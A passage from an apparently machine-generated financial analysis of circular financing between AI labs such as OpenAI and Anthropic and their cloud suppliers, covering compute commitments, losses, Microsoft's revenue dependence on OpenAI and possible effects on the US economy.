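Money can also circulate among more than two companies. In the same November deal, the chipmaker Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion. Anthropic can pay that money to Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft can use it to buy Nvidia's chips.

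#### How much of the money is circular

The recent agreements with Anthropic put an upper bound on how much of its spending the cloud companies could be financing. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the Google and Amazon amounts, which include money that the two companies have promised but not yet paid.

| $ billion | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Recent and promised financing | Financing as a share of spending |
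|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | 30 | 25% |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 20 | 18% |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | 5 | 11% |
| **Total** | **276.2** | **55** | **20%** |

Even if the three companies pay everything they have promised, Anthropic must get about four-fifths of the money from customers, other investors or lenders. The table leaves out earlier investments by Google and Amazon, which began in 2023, but Anthropic has probably already spent much of that money. Microsoft's remaining investment in OpenAI can cover an even smaller share of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, because Microsoft has already paid nearly all it promised.

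Up to $20 billion of Google's financing for Anthropic depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses its targets. Anthropic had always exceeded its targets and had drawn none of this money by the end of June. But if its sales slowed, Anthropic could lose access to the money just when it needed it.

Broadcom, which leases TPU systems to Anthropic, also lends it money for the rent. The loans can reach $42 billion and carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt instead of collecting in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed $1 this way and repaid it after five years, it would owe about $1.54. Borrowing is riskier for Anthropic than selling shares, because it has to repay the debt even if the computing earns nothing.

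### OpenAI's finances

| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss, including pay in shares | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the operating losses. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's loss at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter. Most of the difference is probably employees' pay in shares, which costs no cash.

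OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue and a $13.5 billion loss, so its costs were $23.5 billion. It paid $10 billion of that, or 43%, to Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors reports a similar share in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, where an earlier set of OpenAI accounts shows close to half of $34 billion in costs going to Microsoft.

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, when it expects revenue to triple from $35 billion to $105 billion. Revenue grew more than 30% in the latest quarter, but to reach $105 billion it would have to grow about 30% in each of the five quarters through the end of 2027.

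These forecasts imply that OpenAI will spend about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. If its revenue only doubled in 2027, to $70 billion, and its spending stayed as forecast, it would need $75 billion from investors and lenders instead of $40 billion. The shortfall would actually be somewhat smaller, because OpenAI would share less revenue with Microsoft and need fewer machines to serve its customers.

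OpenAI's sales figures have also caused confusion. In October it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to Landymore. *Annualized revenue* is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it can differ a lot from a company's actual revenue for a year. At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI would take in $40 billion a year.

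OpenAI's computing plans have grown too. In February it told investors that its computing bill would be around $600 billion, but a July presentation put it at $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Its actual commitments through 2030 are about $750 billion, according to *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026). Its $250 billion order from Microsoft would be a third of those commitments.

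OpenAI also forecast in the July presentation that it would use $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030. If that total still holds, OpenAI would use about $193 billion of it from 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. OpenAI therefore expected to depend on outside money even more after 2027 than it does now.

### Anthropic's finances

Anthropic's filings for its initial public offering give much firmer numbers. The 2 November version puts the company's signed computing and infrastructure commitments at $895.4 billion, according to Sean. The Google commitment had risen to $121.3 billion, from $114.5 billion in the first version.

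| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Ends | If Anthropic needs less computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | 2033 | It must pay the difference |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | 2036 | It must pay the difference |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | 2033 | It must pay, except for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to 120.5 | 2029 | From early 2027 it can cancel with 90 days' notice |

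Anthropic also leases the TPU systems from Broadcom and has committed $11.6 billion to Akamai, a smaller cloud company. The $895.4 billion therefore combines firm debts with arrangements that Anthropic could leave. SpaceXAI, part of SpaceX, has the weakest protection of the four suppliers in the table because it could lose about $3.1 billion a month at three months' notice.

Anthropic's immediate bills look affordable, since it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments and owed $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September. But at the third quarter's rate its revenue is only $68 billion a year, so without further growth these payments would exceed its revenue.

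In the third quarter, computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio while paying the $69.8 billion, it would need about $120 billion of revenue over the year, so its revenue would have to grow roughly 24% a quarter. Revenue grew about twice that fast in the third quarter. Anthropic's later commitments are harder to judge, because more than $800 billion falls due after September 2027.

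Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic's computing bills are largely fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. Fixed bills help Anthropic when sales rise, because each new customer adds revenue but little extra computing cost. But if customers moved to a better or cheaper model, Anthropic would lose the revenue and still owe for the computing.

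Anthropic has also reported a loss of about $80 billion, but this is a poor measure of its ability to pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the loss to notes that convert into shares. When the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record a larger liability and charge the increase against profit, although it paid out no money. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion.

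The same notes are a large asset for Amazon. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Amazon valued its whole Anthropic position at $238.7 billion at the end of September. That is more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon could lose much more on its position than on the cloud contract.

### The 70% estimate

Soon after Microsoft first disclosed its revenue from OpenAI, Bloomberg estimated that OpenAI accounted for more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue in fiscal 2026, and likely about 70%. Bloomberg divided the $24.1 billion from OpenAI by about $34 billion, its estimate of Microsoft's total AI revenue for the year, according to a quotation in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At.

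Microsoft has never published its total AI revenue for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. It had said only that its AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year by March 2026, up 123% from a year earlier. Growth of 123% a year is about 22% a quarter. If AI revenue was $9.3 billion in January to March 2026, a quarter of $37 billion, and grew steadily, it was about $6.2 billion in July to September 2025, $7.6 billion in October to December and $11.3 billion in April to June 2026, for a total of about $34 billion.

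Actual growth was probably less steady, but that alone wouldn't change the estimate much. OpenAI's share would be below half only if Microsoft's AI revenue for the year exceeded $48 billion, which seems unlikely given an annual rate of $37 billion nine months into the year.

A bigger weakness is that the two numbers may not cover the same things. The $24.1 billion includes OpenAI's revenue share, and it isn't clear whether Microsoft counts that as AI revenue. If $5 billion of it was revenue share and Microsoft's AI total excludes that, OpenAI's part falls to $19.1 billion out of $34 billion, or 56%. 杨's *微软AI营收严重依赖OpenAI，营收占比或达70%* reports that KeyBanc analyst Jackson Ader called the split between services and revenue share a key open question.

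So "more than half" is fairly safe and "70%" is a reasonable guess. The estimate also fits Microsoft's statement that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue comes from outside the leading AI labs, because most of what it sells through its cloud isn't AI.

The Next Web's *Microsoft's AI business is booming* describes how Microsoft has tried to reduce this dependence by building its own models and investing in Anthropic. 杨 adds that most of Microsoft's roughly $51 billion of new orders in the quarter to June came from customers other than AI start-ups. Those orders will take time to affect revenue, and OpenAI's payments have grown quickly since that quarter.

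### Replies to the worry

#### The AI companies' sales are growing

OpenAI and Anthropic each increased revenue by almost half in one quarter. OpenAI's growth followed a slower period and came from newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

This can solve the problem only if sales grow by more dollars than costs do, which didn't happen at OpenAI in the third quarter. Its revenue rose by about $3.3 billion, but its operating loss also rose, by $0.8 billion according to the Wall Street Journal's figures. Costs therefore rose by about $4.1 billion, or $1.24 for each added dollar of revenue.

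Anthropic did better, with computing and infrastructure costs rising by about 79 cents for each added dollar of revenue. But those costs grew 77% in the quarter, much faster than sales. They have still fallen relative to revenue since the first half of 2025, when they were about twice its revenue. One quarter's figures can also be misleading, because AI companies pay for machines to train models before those models bring in revenue.

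#### Demand exceeds supply

Microsoft and Google both say they could sell more computing if they had it. If that is still true when the new data centers open, they could sell other customers any computing that one customer can't pay for.

But OpenAI and Anthropic are a large part of the demand. If either had to cut back, the shortage would shrink just when the cloud companies were relying on it. The reply therefore holds only if there is enough demand from other customers, at prices that cover the cost of the machines.

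The evidence on prices is mixed. Microsoft said in October that customers were paying more per token than it had expected. But around the start of December, The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Both could be true, since servers without power or a suitable building are worth much less than those already running in a Microsoft data center.

#### The cloud companies can rent the machines to someone else

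Computing capacity is easiest to rent out when it consists of standard chips in finished data centers and the amount is small. Renting out a few thousand chips would hardly affect the market, but finding customers for half of what OpenAI uses might require a large discount.

If OpenAI gave up some machines, Microsoft could perhaps use them to fill its order from Anthropic, whose contract began in November and is worth about $6.7 billion a year on average. Some of the rented capacity that Microsoft is waiting for is late, and Anthropic can cancel any part of its order that Microsoft fails to deliver. Using the machines for Anthropic would protect Microsoft from OpenAI's problems, but not from a downturn that hurt all AI companies.

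### If OpenAI bought half as much

OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the September quarter. A 20% share of OpenAI's sales, which were also $10 billion, would account for $2 billion of that. The other $8 billion, or $32 billion a year, would be for computing.

Suppose the computing has a gross margin of 40%. It then costs Microsoft $19.2 billion a year to provide, of which $12 billion might be depreciation. If OpenAI cut its purchases in half, Microsoft would lose $16 billion a year of revenue. Half the computing costs $9.6 billion a year to provide, and switching off the machines might save $1.8 billion of that in electricity and similar costs. Microsoft would still bear the other $7.8 billion, for depreciation, rent and most staff.

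| What Microsoft does with the spare machines ($ billion a year) | Revenue lost | Costs saved | Operating profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them idle | 16.0 | 1.8 | 14.2 |
| Rents out half at the same price | 8.0 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| Rents out all of them at a 25% discount | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

In the worst case, Microsoft would lose about 4% of its total revenue at the latest quarter's rate, and about 8% of its after-tax profit excluding its OpenAI stake. Microsoft could easily survive that, but investors would notice Azure's slower growth. With $4 billion less revenue in the September quarter, Azure would have grown 30% instead of 48%.

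If OpenAI's sales also halved, Microsoft would lose another $4 billion a year from its share of OpenAI's revenue. Nearly all of this would come out of profit, and renting the machines to others wouldn't replace it. Microsoft would then lose a total of $20 billion of revenue a year and, if all the machines sat idle, about $18 billion of operating profit.

These figures cover only machines that OpenAI already uses, and its unfilled order is several times its current yearly spending. The longer Microsoft builds and signs leases before OpenAI pays, the more money Microsoft would lose if OpenAI cut back.

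### Events since 28 October

Anthropic has become much better able to pay since the October reports. It raised more than $100 billion in its public offering in November, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Dina. Together with the cash it held in September, that would cover more than three years of payments at the current rate of $69.8 billion a year, even with no revenue. The company's market value has since fallen to about $1.4 trillion, but this doesn't affect the money it has already received.

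OpenAI's news has been worse, apart from its sales growth. In early December it was still trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after shrinking the round and giving investors more time. The $20 billion would cover about six months of its expected cash use in 2027. OpenAI presumably has money left from earlier rounds, but as a private company it doesn't publish its cash balance.

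Borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies. It has put off its public offering, and two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improves. OpenAI could still raise money at a lower valuation, but it would have to give up more of the company for each dollar.

The events have therefore helped Google more than Microsoft. Google Cloud's largest publicly known commitment comes from Anthropic, which now has ample cash. The effect on Amazon is more mixed because it has large contracts with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft depends mostly on OpenAI, which needs new money soon. There is no sign that OpenAI has missed a payment to Microsoft, and its revenue is rising fast enough that investors may well keep funding it.

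### The data center boom and the US economy

If the AI companies couldn't pay, the cloud companies would build less. The damage to the wider economy would depend partly on how much the building has contributed so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated that the building had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. He estimated that the accompanying rise in share prices brought the total to about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

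The effect, about $100 billion or 0.3% of GDP, is small compared with total spending on data centers and their equipment, which is roughly $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. Furman counted only the spending above the 2015–2022 trend, and that excess was 1.3% of GDP. About 1 percentage point of it went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American production.

Furman ran these numbers through FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which also accounts for interest rates. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand led to higher rates, which held back other investment, such as housing. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, which Furman thinks are beginning to appear but are still small and debatable.

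The model works about the same way in reverse. If the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year and a quarter point lower the year after. That would hurt but would be far from a recession. Foreign suppliers would bear much of the fall in spending, just as they received much of the money during the boom.

Furman stresses that this is one model and "not the definitive truth". The model simulates a drop in spending and share prices, and is probably less informative about what would happen if borrowers defaulted. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026), which presents a paper by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, warns that companies increasingly finance data centers through forms of debt that hide the real risk. If AI companies stopped paying, some of the losses could fall on lenders who don't know how much they depend on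 OpenAI or Anthropic, and those lenders might then lend less to other businesses.
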